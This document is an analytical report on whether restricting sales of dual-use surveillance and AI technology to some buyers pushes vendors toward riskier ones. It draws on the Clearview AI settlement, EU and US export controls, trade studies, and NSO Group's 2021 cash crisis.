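# When Restricting One Class of Customer Pushes AI Vendors Toward Riskier Markets

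## What a customer restriction is and what counts as displacement

In May 2022 Clearview AI, a US company that sells a search engine for faces, settled a privacy lawsuit in Illinois by agreeing to deny most private businesses and individuals in the United States access to its database. It could still sell to federal agencies and to police forces in the other 49 states. Earlier that year its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, had said the company would focus on marketing to federal agencies, according to The Record's *Clearview AI agrees to block US commercial access*.

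The settlement is an example of a customer restriction, a rule that closes a technology to some buyers and leaves it open to others. The excluded buyers form a customer class, a group defined by who they are, such as police forces, private firms or companies owned from one country. Governments, courts and companies use these restrictions mostly for dual-use technology, which has both legitimate civilian or policing uses and seriously harmful ones. A phone-interception system, for example, can help police trace a kidnapper or help a government follow its critics. Restricting who can buy the technology can in principle prevent the harmful uses while still allowing the legitimate ones.

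After a restriction, the vendor still has a product to sell and the barred buyer still wants it, so some of the trade may move elsewhere, possibly to worse buyers or less careful sellers. Displacement means any sale or activity that appears in one place because a restriction stopped it in another.

### Four ways to close a market to a class of customers

Export licensing works mostly deal by deal. A company that wants to ship a controlled item abroad applies to its government, which reviews the item, the destination and the end user before granting or refusing permission. In Europe the common rules come from the Dual-Use Regulation of the European Union (2021), and national authorities decide the applications. An individual licence covers one exporter and one end user or consignee. A global licence can cover several items and destinations, but the exporter must have an internal compliance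 programme. Any exporter that meets the conditions of a general licence can use it, mainly for shipments to close partners such as Japan and Canada.

EU member states rarely refuse applications to export cyber-surveillance items. In 2024 they received 320 applications, granted 293 authorisations and issued 13 denials, down from 20 denials in 2023, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Denials made up about 4% of decisions. That figure leaves out exporters who never applied because they expected a refusal, so it probably understates how much trade the system stops. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reports that 233 of the applications concerned telecommunications interception systems, 46 concerned monitoring software and 18 concerned intrusion software, the category closest to spyware.

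The EU regulation also makes it harder for a buyer or exporter refused in one member state to try quietly in another. Before a national authority licenses the export of a listed item, it must check whether another member state has refused an "essentially identical transaction", and it must consult any state that has. That state normally has ten working days to say whether the two deals match, and if it doesn't reply, they are treated as not matching. The authority may still grant the licence, but it must then notify the other members and the Commission and explain its decision. The procedure does not restrict vendors outside the Union.

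A listing names the unwanted customer in advance. The best-known example is the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has published since 1997. It first covered organisations that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities* includes the protection of human rights in those interests. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides on listings. To add an organisation, it needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the organisation is involved in such activities or poses a significant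 risk of becoming involved.

Once an organisation is on the list, anyone sending it items covered by US export rules needs a licence for whichever of those items its entry specifies. The requirement applies to exports from the United States, re-exports from third countries and transfers within a country. It can also cover some goods made abroad. For most entries BIS applies a presumption of denial, so applicants should expect to be refused.

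The Entity List, often called a blacklist, restricts only what goes to a listed organisation. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) confirm that US companies may still deal with the organisation and buy from it, although BIS treats any transaction with it as a red flag. BIS has no jurisdiction over imports into the United States, and its rules do not in themselves prohibit bank transfers. Other US sanctions lists may separately forbid some of these dealings.

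A listing also does not automatically cover a legally separate subsidiary or sister company, unless that company acts as a front. A listed buyer with many affiliates could exploit this gap. BIS issued a rule in September 2025 to extend controls to affiliates of certain listed organisations, then suspended it that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through 10 January 2027.

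Politics affects who goes on the list and when. Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) reported that an interagency panel approved adding the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. At that point, in June 2026, the US had not updated the list since the previous October, the longest gap in over a decade according to Zawya's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*. Other governments keep lists too. In April 2025, China put 16 US organisations on its export control list and banned dual-use exports to them. It has since suspended those measures, most recently for two months from 10 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

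Court settlements are rarer, and their terms vary more because the parties write them. The American Civil Liberties Union and five other groups sued Clearview in May 2020 under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022) gave the settlement legal force without a trial or any admission of liability. It permanently bars Clearview from giving private firms and individuals access to the database, paid or free, except where the Illinois act allows it. It also bars access for government employees acting on their own account. Clearview may not provide access to Illinois state and local agencies, including the police, for five years, until May 2027. It can still serve federal agencies, even in Illinois.

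A vendor can also decide not to sell to someone. ETCentric's *Clearview to Limit Sales After Settling Illinois Privacy Lawsuit* reports that Clearview said in 2020, two years before it settled, that it would stop working with private companies. A vendor can adopt such a policy quickly and apply it to buyers that no law covers, but can drop it just as quickly. The consent order took away much of Clearview's freedom to do so, because the plaintiffs can now go back to court to enforce the order.

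### Redirection, substitution and relocation

Displacement takes three forms, and a single restriction can produce more than one of them.

Redirection means that a restricted vendor sells more to other buyers. For example, a face-search company that can no longer sell to shops might sign up more police forces. Substitution means that a restricted buyer gets the same capability from another vendor. A company that may not buy advanced chips might rent time on them from a foreign data centre. Relocation means that a firm, its owners or its engineers move to a jurisdiction where the restriction does not apply. A spyware developer that cannot get export licences at home might open an office in a country that does not require them.

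US law has recognised substitution as a problem for decades. In an older export statute, Public Law 95-52, Congress required the President to consider whether a product was available abroad without restriction, in significant quantities and at comparable quality. If the President imposed national security controls on such a product anyway, he was then to negotiate with the foreign governments concerned to close off the other supply. The current law is less exacting, but the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* on export controls still accepts that one country's controls are generally less effective when the item is widely available from foreign sources. Such controls can still have some effect, because a barred buyer may have to pay more, wait longer or accept something worse.

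The data-centre example comes from a rule that BIS (2026) issued in November 2026 to stop customers from getting around chip restrictions by using the chips remotely in third countries. Morrison Foerster's legal analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that the chips now need a licence, wherever the data centre is, if it provides "significant" computing power to a customer that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule treats renting access to chips much like buying them. It is sensible to judge substitution in general the same way, by whether the buyer ends up able to do the same thing.

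The likely form of displacement depends a good deal on whether the restriction binds the buyer or the vendor. International Business Times' *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the United States restricted technology shipments to seven Southeast Asian companies amid suspicions that AI chips were being diverted to China. A measure like this binds the buyer. Every seller under US rules has to stop supplying the named companies, but each seller may lose only a small part of its market. The buyers lose all those suppliers at once, so they have the stronger reason to look elsewhere, and substitution is the main form of displacement to expect.

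The Clearview order binds only Clearview, so the company's former private customers can switch to a competitor without needing a foreign supplier. Clearview has lost a whole category of customer and has good reason to make up the revenue from its remaining buyers. Redirection and substitution can therefore happen at the same time within one country.

When the Commerce Department put the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group on the Entity List in 2021, it restricted NSO as a buyer of US goods and technology but did not prohibit any sales of spyware. The listing is easy to mistake for a customer restriction because BIS, in *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), cited NSO's sales to governments that had targeted journalists and activists. Capito, Van Grack and Wren (2021), in *Recent Additions to Entity List Part of Broader U.S. Effort Targeting Spyware*, thought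 that the listed companies might find other suppliers. Any effect on whom such a vendor sells to is indirect, and works through its costs, reputation and investors.

### What makes a buyer riskier

Most arguments about displacement rest on the fear that trade will move to riskier buyers, so "riskier" needs a definition. A buyer's risk depends first on what it probably wants the technology for and how badly that use could hurt someone. It also depends on legal oversight, because a buyer that answers to courts, auditors or a free press has more to lose from abusing the technology. A buyer that can resell the technology or pass it on adds the risks of everyone who later receives it.

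The remaining consideration is whether anyone can detect misuse and cut off access afterwards. A vendor that runs a search service on its own servers can keep logs and close accounts, but one that has shipped interception equipment often can do neither. Under US export rules, the government can add an organisation to the Entity List for obstructing a check on how it uses US goods. A host government's sustained refusal to cooperate with checks can also count against the organisation, even when the organisation has no control over that refusal.

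These considerations can conflict, and the type of buyer is a poor guide to them. Poland is an EU democracy with courts and elections. Yet Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, reported that Polish prosecutors have charged nine people in an investigation into surveillance with NSO's Pegasus spyware, and that the prime minister and the company disagree about whether NSO could see the data collected.

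Private firms and police forces are the hardest pair to rank by risk. The Clearview order seems to treat private buyers as the greater danger, since it permanently bars sales to them but still allows sales to most police forces. There is a case for this, because private buyers are far more numerous and no judge reviews a search by a shop or a stalker. But police, unlike shops, can arrest someone because of a false match, and immigration officers can detain and deport people. *Clearview AI Banned From Selling Facial Recognition Database Access to Companies* (2022), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, reported both the ban on private sales and documents suggesting that the immigration agency ICE had at least considered using facial recognition to track people.

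The order's ranking probably also reflects the law available to the plaintiffs. The Illinois act regulates private entities and exempts contractors working for state and local government, which gave the plaintiffs more leverage over Clearview's private sales than over its police contracts. It would be a mistake to read the terms as a considered judgment that police are the safer customers. The claim that a restriction pushed a vendor toward "worse" buyers is ambiguous unless the person making it specifies the kind of risk.

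### What a claim of displacement has to show

A claim that a restriction backfired needs separate evidence that the new sale happened, that it would not have happened without the restriction, and that it did more harm than the sale it replaced would have.

Sales are hard to prove because surveillance vendors and their customers rarely publish contracts. Official statistics are of limited help. Inside Telecom's *EU Failing to Curb Surveillance Exports to Rights-Abusing Regimes, Report Warns* says Human Rights Watch has criticised the European Commission's reporting guidelines for separating the type of technology from the country of destination, which makes it difficult to trace a particular export. A reader can learn that member states approved interception systems, and that they approved exports to a given country, but not whether the systems went there. A vendor's announcement of a new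 strategy is even weaker evidence. Ton-That's remark about federal agencies shows what Clearview intended to do, but not whether it signed a contract.

Most claims of displacement are hard to support because they depend on what would have happened without the restriction. Suppose a vendor has 40 police customers when a court bars it from selling to private firms, and 60 two years later. If its police business was already growing and would have reached 55 without the court's order, the restriction accounts for only five of the 20 new customers. The 55 is an estimate, and the claim depends on its accuracy. Comparisons with similar vendors that faced no restriction can help, as can internal documents showing why a company pursued a particular buyer.

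Clearview had announced its exit from the private market in 2020 and its federal focus before its settlement with the ACLU, which it called "a huge win", as Biometric Update's *Clearview settles biometric data privacy lawsuit with ACLU* reported. On that evidence, the order mostly made permanent a choice the company had already announced, so later growth in its federal business would be weak evidence of displacement. However, the lawsuit also dates from 2020. If Clearview gave up private customers partly because it expected to lose them in court, the legal pressure was already having an effect two years before the judge signed the order, and a study that measured changes only from May 2022 would miss that effect.

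The comparison of harms depends on the form of displacement. With redirection, the comparison is between two buyers, such as a police force that gains access and a retailer that loses it. With substitution, the buyer stays the same and the comparison is between suppliers, including whether the new one screens its customers, keeps logs and can cut off access. With relocation, the vendor and even its customers may stay the same while the regulator changes. If the new sale is as harmful as the old one, the restriction has failed to prevent that harm but has not added to it. A less harmful sale also counts as displacement, and it is a good result for whoever imposed the restriction.

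A restriction that stops ten harmful sales but causes one worse sale may still be worth having. Judging whether it is requires the leakage rate, which is the harm the restriction causes elsewhere divided by the harm it prevents where it applies.

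## Why losing one buyer can change sales to the others

Redirection is harder to explain for software than for most products, because once a vendor has written a phone-interception program, another copy costs it almost nothing. Suppose a government with a poor human rights record offers $5 million a year for the program. The vendor should already have signed the contract if it is worth more than the trouble it brings, and should keep refusing if it is worth less. That comparison doesn't involve the vendor's other customers, so losing one of them should not change the decision.

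Anyone who claims that a ban pushed a vendor toward worse buyers therefore has to explain how losing one sale led the vendor to make another. This could happen in at least four ways.

### What connects one sale to another

One reason is limited staff capacity. Another copy of the software may cost little to make, but engineers still have to install the system, train the customer's officers and keep the product working. If safe customers already take up all the engineers' time, the vendor has to give up a safe contract to take on a risky one. If sales to some of those safe customers are then banned, the engineers have time to spare and the vendor can take the risky contract without giving up a safe one. Limited computing capacity could have a similar effect on AI developers.

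Economists call this rising marginal cost, meaning that each extra unit costs more to supply than the one before. Bown and Crowley (2007), in *Trade deflection and trade depression*, modelled three countries, each with one firm that sells at home and abroad. Each firm divides its output so that the last unit earns the same in every market after tariffs. If one country puts a tariff on a firm's goods, the firm sells less there and its total output falls. Making one more unit then costs less, so the firm can profitably sell more in the third country. Bown and Crowley note that this result "relies critically" on rising marginal cost. If every unit cost the same to make, the firm could treat each market separately and the tariff would not affect its sales elsewhere. Redirection therefore looks puzzling for software that costs nothing to copy, which is an extreme case of constant cost.

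Selling to one customer can also hurt a vendor's reputation with others. A police force in a democracy, for example, may not want to share a supplier with a government that jails journalists. The more respectable business a vendor has, the more it could lose by making a risky sale. A ban that takes away most of its respectable customers therefore gives it less reason to refuse such sales.

Losing a buyer can also leave a vendor without enough revenue to cover wages and interest on its debts. Refusing a risky contract may then lead to insolvency rather than just a lower profit. Managers who doubt that the firm will last the year also have less reason to worry about the damage from a risky sale, which usually comes later.

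Finally, most vendors have not approached every possible buyer. A face-search company that loses its private customers still employs the salespeople who served them and can send them to police forces or foreign ministries instead. The company may have been willing to sell to these buyers all along, but its salespeople were busy with others.

A restriction can also reduce sales to risky customers, because vendors have fixed costs. A vendor has to pay for research, offices and core staff however many customers it has. If the barred buyers covered most of that expense, the vendor may close, and then its risky customers lose their supplier.

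### One restriction, four vendors

In an invented example, four vendors can each earn $12 million a year from safe buyers if they refuse to sell to risky ones. A vendor that also sells to risky buyers loses half of that revenue. A restriction then bars the buyers who provide two-thirds of the safe revenue, cutting it from $12 million to $4 million per vendor. The reputational cost of selling to risky buyers therefore falls from $6 million to $2 million a year.

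Each vendor sells to risky buyers if their revenue exceeds this cost. It closes if it would lose money either way.

| Vendor | Fixed cost | Revenue offered by risky buyers | Profit before the restriction (refusing / selling) | Profit after it (refusing / selling) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 9 / 4 | 1 / 0 | No change: refuses both times |
| B | 3 | 5 | 9 / 8 | 1 / 4 | Redirection: begins selling to risky buyers |
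| C | 3 | 7 | 9 / 10 | 1 / 6 | No change: sells to risky buyers both times |
| D | 10 | 7 | 2 / 3 | −6 / −1 | Closure |

Vendor B at first turns down an offer worth 5 because accepting it would cost 6 in safe business. After the restriction, accepting would cost only 2, so B takes the same offer. Vendor C was already selling to risky buyers and continues to do so, as expected in the puzzle. Vendor D was also selling to them, but it cannot pay its fixed costs without the barred customers.

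In this version, fixed costs decide only whether a vendor survives. They can also affect its choice if the managers care about something besides profit. Suppose B's managers dislike the risky contract, or fear prosecution over it, as much as they would dislike losing 4 in profit. After the restriction, selling is worth 0 to them and refusing is worth 1, so they still refuse. Now suppose debt raises B's fixed costs from 3 to 5. Refusing produces a loss of 1, and if no lender will cover it, the firm closes. Selling brings a profit of 2, which is worth −2 to the managers because they view the customer as they did before. They will sell if they would lose more than 2 from closure, perhaps in salaries and shares.

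The restriction is the same in every case. To predict the restriction's effect, a regulator would need to know how much each vendor depends on the barred buyers, what its fixed costs are and which offers it has been turning down. The rejected offers are probably the hardest to find out about.

### When a restriction does more harm than good

Let P be the harm that a restriction prevents where it applies, and E the extra harm it causes elsewhere. Then:

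Leakage rate: L = E / P

Net harm: E − P = P × (L − 1)

Net harm is negative when the restriction reduces harm overall. With a leakage rate of 0.4, a restriction loses 40% of its benefit but is still useful. If the rate is above 1, the restriction does more harm than good. E has to include every form of displacement, including what the barred buyers do with other suppliers' tools and what the vendor's new customers do.

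The leakage rate equals the share of stopped sales that reappear elsewhere, multiplied by how harmful each reappearing sale is compared with a stopped one. If a third of the stopped sales reappear, each has to be more than three times as harmful as a stopped sale before the restriction backfires.

In the example, the restriction stops $8 million of vendor B's sales, and B makes $5 million of new sales to risky buyers. Suppose that the barred buyers cause one unit of harm per million dollars of sales, that the other safe buyers cause none, and that the barred buyers do not find another supplier. The restriction then prevents 8 units of harm. If the risky buyers cause 1.2 units per million, the new sales add 6 units, so the leakage rate is 0.75 and the restriction still reduces total harm. At 3 units per million, the new sales add 15 units, so the leakage rate is about 1.9 and the restriction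 increases total harm by 7 units. The two effects balance at 1.6 units per million.

Vendor D's leakage rate is negative because the closure also ends sales to risky buyers that the restriction did not cover. This gain shrinks if those buyers can get the same thing from someone else.

A restriction on fairly safe customers can most easily do more harm than good, because it prevents little harm and a few bad sales elsewhere can outweigh it. One that keeps a tool from very dangerous buyers can still reduce harm overall even if it shifts many more sales to other customers.

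The formula leaves out the benefits barred buyers would have gotten from legitimate use, so a restriction with a leakage rate below 1 may still not be worthwhile. A redirected sale may also partly replace a competitor's sale. In Bown and Crowley's model, other firms sell less in the market that receives the redirected goods. If a government would have bought a similar tool from a rival anyway, E should include only the additional harm it can do with the redirected tool.

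### What happened to exporters that lost a market

Economists have used records of trade in ordinary goods to study what exporters do when one market becomes harder to sell to. These records are much better than those for surveillance tools. Much of the work concerns antidumping duties, extra tariffs on imports that a government judges to be unfairly cheap.

Bown and Crowley matched US antidumping duties with Japanese exports of about 4,800 products to 37 countries between 1992 and 2001. They tested whether exports of a product to other countries grew faster after the United States imposed a duty on it, controlling for factors such as economic growth and exchange rates. The median duty, about 37%, raised Japanese exports of the same product to the average third country by 5–7%. The increase was larger in Japan's two biggest markets outside the United States, at about 16% in the European Union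 and 20% in South Korea.

Japanese producers might have become more competitive everywhere, which would have both prompted US duties and raised exports to other countries. Bown and Crowley therefore tested whether the duties predicted export growth in the year before they were imposed, and found that they did not. One alternative method, applied to their smaller sample, gave a similar estimate of the duties' effect, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

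*Sanctions and export deflection* (Haidar, 2017) estimated how much of Iran's lost export trade moved to other countries, a share that the 5–7% increase in each third market does not measure for the lost US trade. In March 2008 the United States, the EU, Canada and Australia imposed sanctions that made it more expensive for Iranian firms to sell them non-oil goods. Using 1.8 million customs transactions by nearly 36,000 exporters from January 2006 to June 2011, Haidar found that exporters redirected about two-thirds of the value of the lost exports to other countries. They cut their prices to do so, and the new destinations were politically friendlier to Iran.

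That is close to what critics of customer restrictions fear, but two-thirds is the share of sales that reappeared, not a leakage rate. If the same share of stopped surveillance sales reappeared, the new sales would have to be on average more than one and a half times as harmful as the old ones for the restriction to do net harm. Haidar also could not rule out that some redirected goods passed through the United Arab Emirates to the countries that had imposed the sanctions.

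Not every Iranian exporter managed to redirect its sales. Large exporters redirected more than small ones, and firms were more likely to move sales to a country where they already did business. The average number of firms exporting in a quarter fell from 7,359 before the sanctions to 6,001 afterwards, while average exports per firm nearly doubled. Many smaller firms appear to have stopped exporting.

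Chinese exporters responded differently from Japanese ones. In *China's export growth and the China safeguard* (2010), Bown and Crowley studied US and EU antidumping duties on Chinese goods between 1992 and 2001, comparing the growth of Chinese exports to 38 markets with that of Indian exports of the same products to the same markets. They found no systematic redirection of Chinese exports to other countries, and some weak evidence of the reverse. After a US duty of average size (125% for China), Chinese exports of the affected product to other countries grew about 20 percentage points more slowly relative to India's.

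Bown and Crowley offer several possible reasons, and most have a counterpart among surveillance vendors. Some goods may have been made to US or European retailers' specifications, so other buyers did not want them. Chinese firms were new to world trade and may have lacked contacts in other markets. Some production may have moved to another country. Exporters may also have held back because they expected other governments to impose duties too, although the data cannot separate the effects of this caution from those of duties that were actually imposed.

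Data on individual firms help explain the difference between the Japanese and Chinese results. *Navigating Trade Policy Shocks* (Meng and Wang 2023), a working paper from the CESifo research network, uses Chinese customs records from 2000 to 2015 and antidumping duties imposed by 26 trading partners. It compares firms' exports of products that faced a duty somewhere with exports of similar products that never faced one, looking only at sales to countries without the duty. A 10% duty made a firm about 4 percentage points less likely to enter a new market with the product and nearly 3 points more likely to leave an existing one. But firms that stayed in those markets exported about 4% more to them for each percentage point of duty, and somewhat more than that to high-income countries. The effect declined after about three years.

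Some firms were therefore retreating while others expanded, so national figures could show either result, depending on which group was larger. Meng and Wang acknowledge, however, that another study of Chinese firms, by Bao, Blonigen and Yu, found that exporters reduced the quantities they sold to other markets. They suggest that the results may differ because the studies covered different periods and used different methods.

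Meng and Wang also found that the continuing exporters improved product quality, especially for goods sold to rich countries. Redirected sales do not have to go to less demanding customers. The Iranian exporters turned to friendlier governments because sanctions had made the large Western markets more expensive, while a Chinese firm facing a duty in one rich country could often sell to another.

Evidence from US export controls is closer to an actual customer ban. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) studied US suppliers with Chinese customers that the US government had added to the Entity List or two similar lists. It compared these suppliers with US firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. In the three years after a listing, the affected suppliers did not gain replacement customers at home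 or in allied countries. Their revenue, profitability and employment fell, and their market value dropped by an average of $857 million.

The suppliers also pulled back from Chinese customers that the lists did not name. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2024), terminations of relationships with customers in the targeted country rose by 50–75%, and the formation of new ones fell by 60–68%. Crosignani and colleagues think suppliers feared further controls, or worried that an unlisted customer would pass the goods to a listed one. The restriction made vendors more cautious about similar buyers instead of redirecting sales to them.

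The Iranian exporters tended to move sales to countries they already served, the firms Meng and Wang studied expanded in existing markets but entered fewer new ones, and the US suppliers found few new customers. This suggests that a vendor that loses one class of buyer will probably try to sell more to the classes it already serves before it looks for new ones.

### How far the trade evidence applies to surveillance tools

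Some of this should also apply to sales bans on surveillance tools. Vendors of these tools need contacts and local knowledge to enter a market too, perhaps more of both, because their buyers are government agencies that purchase in secret. They also have reason to fear that a second government will copy the first one's restriction. For both reasons, vendors are less likely to turn suddenly to unfamiliar buyers than the simplest version of the redirection argument implies.

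The size of the estimates carries over much less well to a ban. An exporter facing a duty can cut its price and keep some sales, whereas a ban removes all revenue from the barred buyers, so it would be a mistake to scale up the effect of a 37% duty to a total ban. The average US duty on Chinese goods was 125%, which was probably closer to a ban in practice, and Bown and Crowley found no redirection of those goods. But the Chinese exporters differed from the Japanese ones in many other ways, so the higher duty may not be the reason.

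In Bown and Crowley's model, sellers redirect sales because selling less in one market makes it cheaper to supply another. This effect should be small for a search service with spare server capacity and larger for a system that needs engineers on site, because they can install it for only so many customers at a time.

The trade studies barely address reputation. A Japanese steelmaker does not usually lose European customers because it starts selling to South Korea. A surveillance vendor, however, can lose respectable customers by selling to risky ones, so if it has already lost them, that can be enough to make a previously unattractive contract worth taking, as with vendor B. Estimates from ordinary goods could therefore understate redirection among vendors that had been refusing risky buyers to protect their reputation.

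Customs records also measure the value of goods, not what buyers do with them. This limitation matters much more for an interception system than for a tonne of steel. The trade studies can help estimate how many lost sales reappear with other buyers, but estimating the relative harm of those sales requires evidence about the particular buyers.

The study by Crosignani and colleagues avoids some of these problems because it concerns export controls on named customers. But the US suppliers in the study were mostly large makers of electronics and industrial machinery, with many other customers and access to bank credit. They could lose a Chinese buyer, cut some jobs and carry on. A surveillance vendor with a dozen government clients and a large loan to repay may not be able to do the same.

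## A vendor short of cash turns to buyers it had refused

NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the spyware Pegasus, owed about $500 million when new customers stopped signing up in 2021. That November its chief executive, Shalev Hulio, proposed selling to governments that the company's own checks had marked as risky. The argument that followed is unusually well documented because the company's lenders and the firm managing its majority owners' fund argued partly in letters that later reached a court.

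### How NSO ran short of money

In 2019 Hulio and his co-founder Omri Lavie bought NSO back from the Californian investment firm Francisco Partners, at a reported value of $1 billion. In *Battle over future of spytech firm NSO*, Cheslow (2022) reported for AFP that Novalpina Capital, a London private equity firm, backed the purchase and borrowed $500 million for it. The two main loans, of $300 million and $177 million, were due in March 2025, according to The Media Line's *Israel's NSO Group at Risk of Defaulting on Debt of $500 Million*. In 2020 NSO had more than 60 customers and an operating profit of $99 million before depreciation and amortisation, about a fifth of what it owed.

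NSO had also cut off at least seven customers since 2019, with contracts worth a combined $80 million to $100 million a year, according to Bloomberg News' *NSO Group Burned Up Most of Its Cash* (2021). That figure comes from one unnamed person with knowledge of the matter. If it is right, the contracts were worth roughly a third of NSO's 2019 revenue, which was slightly above $290 million.

Travère (2021), citing a person familiar with NSO's operations, reported in *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group* that the company had recently ended its contracts with Saudi Arabia and Dubai over human rights concerns. The Saudi contract, signed in 2017, was probably NSO's largest, and Israeli news outlets had put it at $55 million.

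NSO's revenue fell in 2020, to $225 million according to Bloomberg or $243 million according to the rating agency Moody's, then rose 4.1% in the first nine months of 2021. Over those nine months, the cash held by the unit that controls Pegasus fell from $44 million to $16 million, even though the unit's operations brought in $9.7 million. Part of the money went into drone monitoring and data analytics, which NSO hoped would help it move on from Pegasus and attract a buyer. The company had already drawn all of its $30 million bank credit line in 2020.

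In July 2021 a group of 17 media organisations published the Pegasus Project, an investigation drawing on a leak of more than 50,000 phone numbers. The journalists reported that NSO's clients had selected these numbers for surveillance, and that some belonged to journalists, activists and politicians. NSO called the figure exaggerated and denied that the numbers could be a list of Pegasus targets. In the following quarter, its revenue was 4.4% lower than a year earlier and its operating profit was 24% lower. Existing customers evidently kept paying, but new ones were no longer signing contracts.

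In November, the US Commerce Department put NSO on the Entity List, Apple sued the company for targeting iPhone users, and Moody's cut its credit rating to eight levels below investment grade. Isaac Benbenisti, who was due to replace Hulio as chief executive, resigned that month before starting work. By December, traders were quoting NSO's debt at 60 to 70 cents on the dollar, which suggested they thought a default was likely.

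### The proposal and the refusal

By then, Novalpina no longer represented the majority owners. Its partners had fallen out, and the investors in its fund, who held 70% of NSO's parent company, had brought in the consultancy Berkeley Research Group (BRG) to manage the fund and wind it up.

That November, when NSO was at risk of missing payroll, Hulio asked BRG's managers why the company should not start selling to risky clients again, according to a Financial Times report quoted in 9to5Mac's *iPhone spyware maker NSO struggled to make payroll* (2022). He proposed reviving a defunct internal committee to approve sales to customers that NSO's due diligence had flagged as "elevated risk". He presented this as the only way to raise cash quickly enough to pay salaries and service the debt, according to another passage of the report, quoted in ArnoldIT's *NSO Group* (2022).

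BRG's lawyers said no. BRG did lend $10 million to an NSO subsidiary that makes anti-drone equipment, and NSO used the money to pay its staff, according to AppleInsider's *Cash-strapped Pegasus spyware developers wanted to sell to 'red-flag' countries* (2022).

These accounts of what Hulio said all trace back to one newspaper report, published about six months after the meeting. They do not name the countries he had in mind. Gizmodo's *Here’s Why the World’s Most Infamous Spyware Maker Is Broke* describes them as the governments that got NSO into trouble. That may be right, but it is unclear whether those governments included any of the seven customers NSO had dropped.

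The dispute between BRG and the lenders is better documented. AFP reviewed hundreds of pages of documents from a Tel Aviv court case in which BRG was trying to separate three subsidiaries from NSO before the scandal brought them down too. The lenders' lawyers accepted that the publicity called for caution, but objected that BRG had "foreclosed the Company from accepting any new customers" and so worsened the company's cash shortage. BRG's lawyers answered that the lenders wanted it to "blindly sanction" sales to elevated-risk customers without proper internal reviews, which it would not do under any circumstances. A member of BRG's legal team told AFP that nobody would stop NSO from selling to democracies.

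BRG's lawyers also wrote that since the Pegasus Project "the only new potential customer bookings" had come from elevated-risk customers. If that was true, the two sides were describing the same situation, in which refusing elevated-risk customers meant refusing every new customer.

This statement is sometimes cited as the main evidence that pressure on NSO drove it to worse customers, but it concerns potential bookings. It is evidence of who still wanted to buy Pegasus, and does not show that NSO sold it to any of them. BRG also had an interest in describing the buyers this way, because it made BRG's refusal look responsible rather than obstructive.

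Lenders usually want a struggling company to be careful, because they share in its losses but not in its gains. NSO's lenders instead pressed for risky sales, because they already stood to lose much of their money and new contracts would bring in cash to repay them. The owners had much less to gain. BRG later told a London court that the owners' shares were worthless, so most of the proceeds from any new contract would probably have gone to the lenders, while BRG would have had to answer for approving it. The outcome at NSO therefore depended on which of several parties had the power to refuse, whereas in the invented example of vendor B, one set of managers weighed the profit against the risk.

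### Why the US listing probably did not cause the proposal

Some accounts treat the Entity List as the source of NSO's troubles. It is very doubtful that the listing cost the company its most lucrative customers, US law enforcement agencies, as 9to5Mac claims. The listing did not bar US agencies from buying Pegasus, and there is little sign that they had been major customers. *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that the FBI obtained Pegasus in 2019 for limited testing. According to Gizmodo, the bureau also spent most of two years considering a related NSO system, Phantom, and decided against it.

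The dates also suggest that the listing was not the cause. Gizmodo and AppleInsider both place Hulio's proposal before the listing, which took effect on 4 November 2021. For that to be right, the meeting must have happened in the first few days of November, so they could have the order wrong. But even if the meeting came a week or two later, the listing would have been too recent to explain why the company could not pay its staff.

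New bookings had stopped in July, but cash had been falling since before then. In June NSO had $29 million of free cash, according to a Globes article on the Moody's downgrade. If that figure covers the same accounts as Bloomberg's, about half of the fall in cash between January and September came before the Pegasus Project appeared.

The listing may well have deepened the crisis. Moody's warned that new sales could become harder given the actions against NSO, and a blacklisted company is harder to sell or refinance. Israel also shortened the list of countries allowed to receive such exports at about the same time. The disclosures, the listing, Apple's lawsuit and the Israeli change came so close together that nobody can say how much of NSO's later trouble each caused.

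NSO's case therefore supports one step in the displacement argument, that a vendor in financial trouble may reconsider buyers it had been turning away. But it doesn't show that a customer restriction caused the trouble, because no government had barred NSO from selling to its safer customers. Those customers seem to have stayed away because of the scandal, and some of the missing revenue had come from risky customers that NSO itself gave up.

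### Whether any sale followed

Neither the court papers nor the reporting on them identifies a sale that resulted from Hulio's proposal. The best evidence that none followed, at least at first, comes from a second case, BRG's London lawsuit against two of Novalpina's founders. Finbarr O'Connor, who ran BRG's asset management arm, stated in a 2022 filing that Pegasus had received no new customer bookings since July 2021, according to the Indian news site The Wire, which cited the Financial Times. He added that NSO had been unable to service or repay its debts and had reached a forbearance agreement, under which lenders hold off on enforcing a debt.

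NSO called the assertions incorrect and said its products were in strong demand around the world. O'Connor's account could still be true if that demand came from buyers that BRG would not approve. His filing came from a party to a lawsuit and covered only the months up to early 2022, but he was in a position to know.

On this evidence, BRG used its control of the majority stake to stop the sales. Israel's defence ministry licenses NSO's exports and could also have blocked them, but there is no sign that any of these deals got far enough for the ministry to decide.

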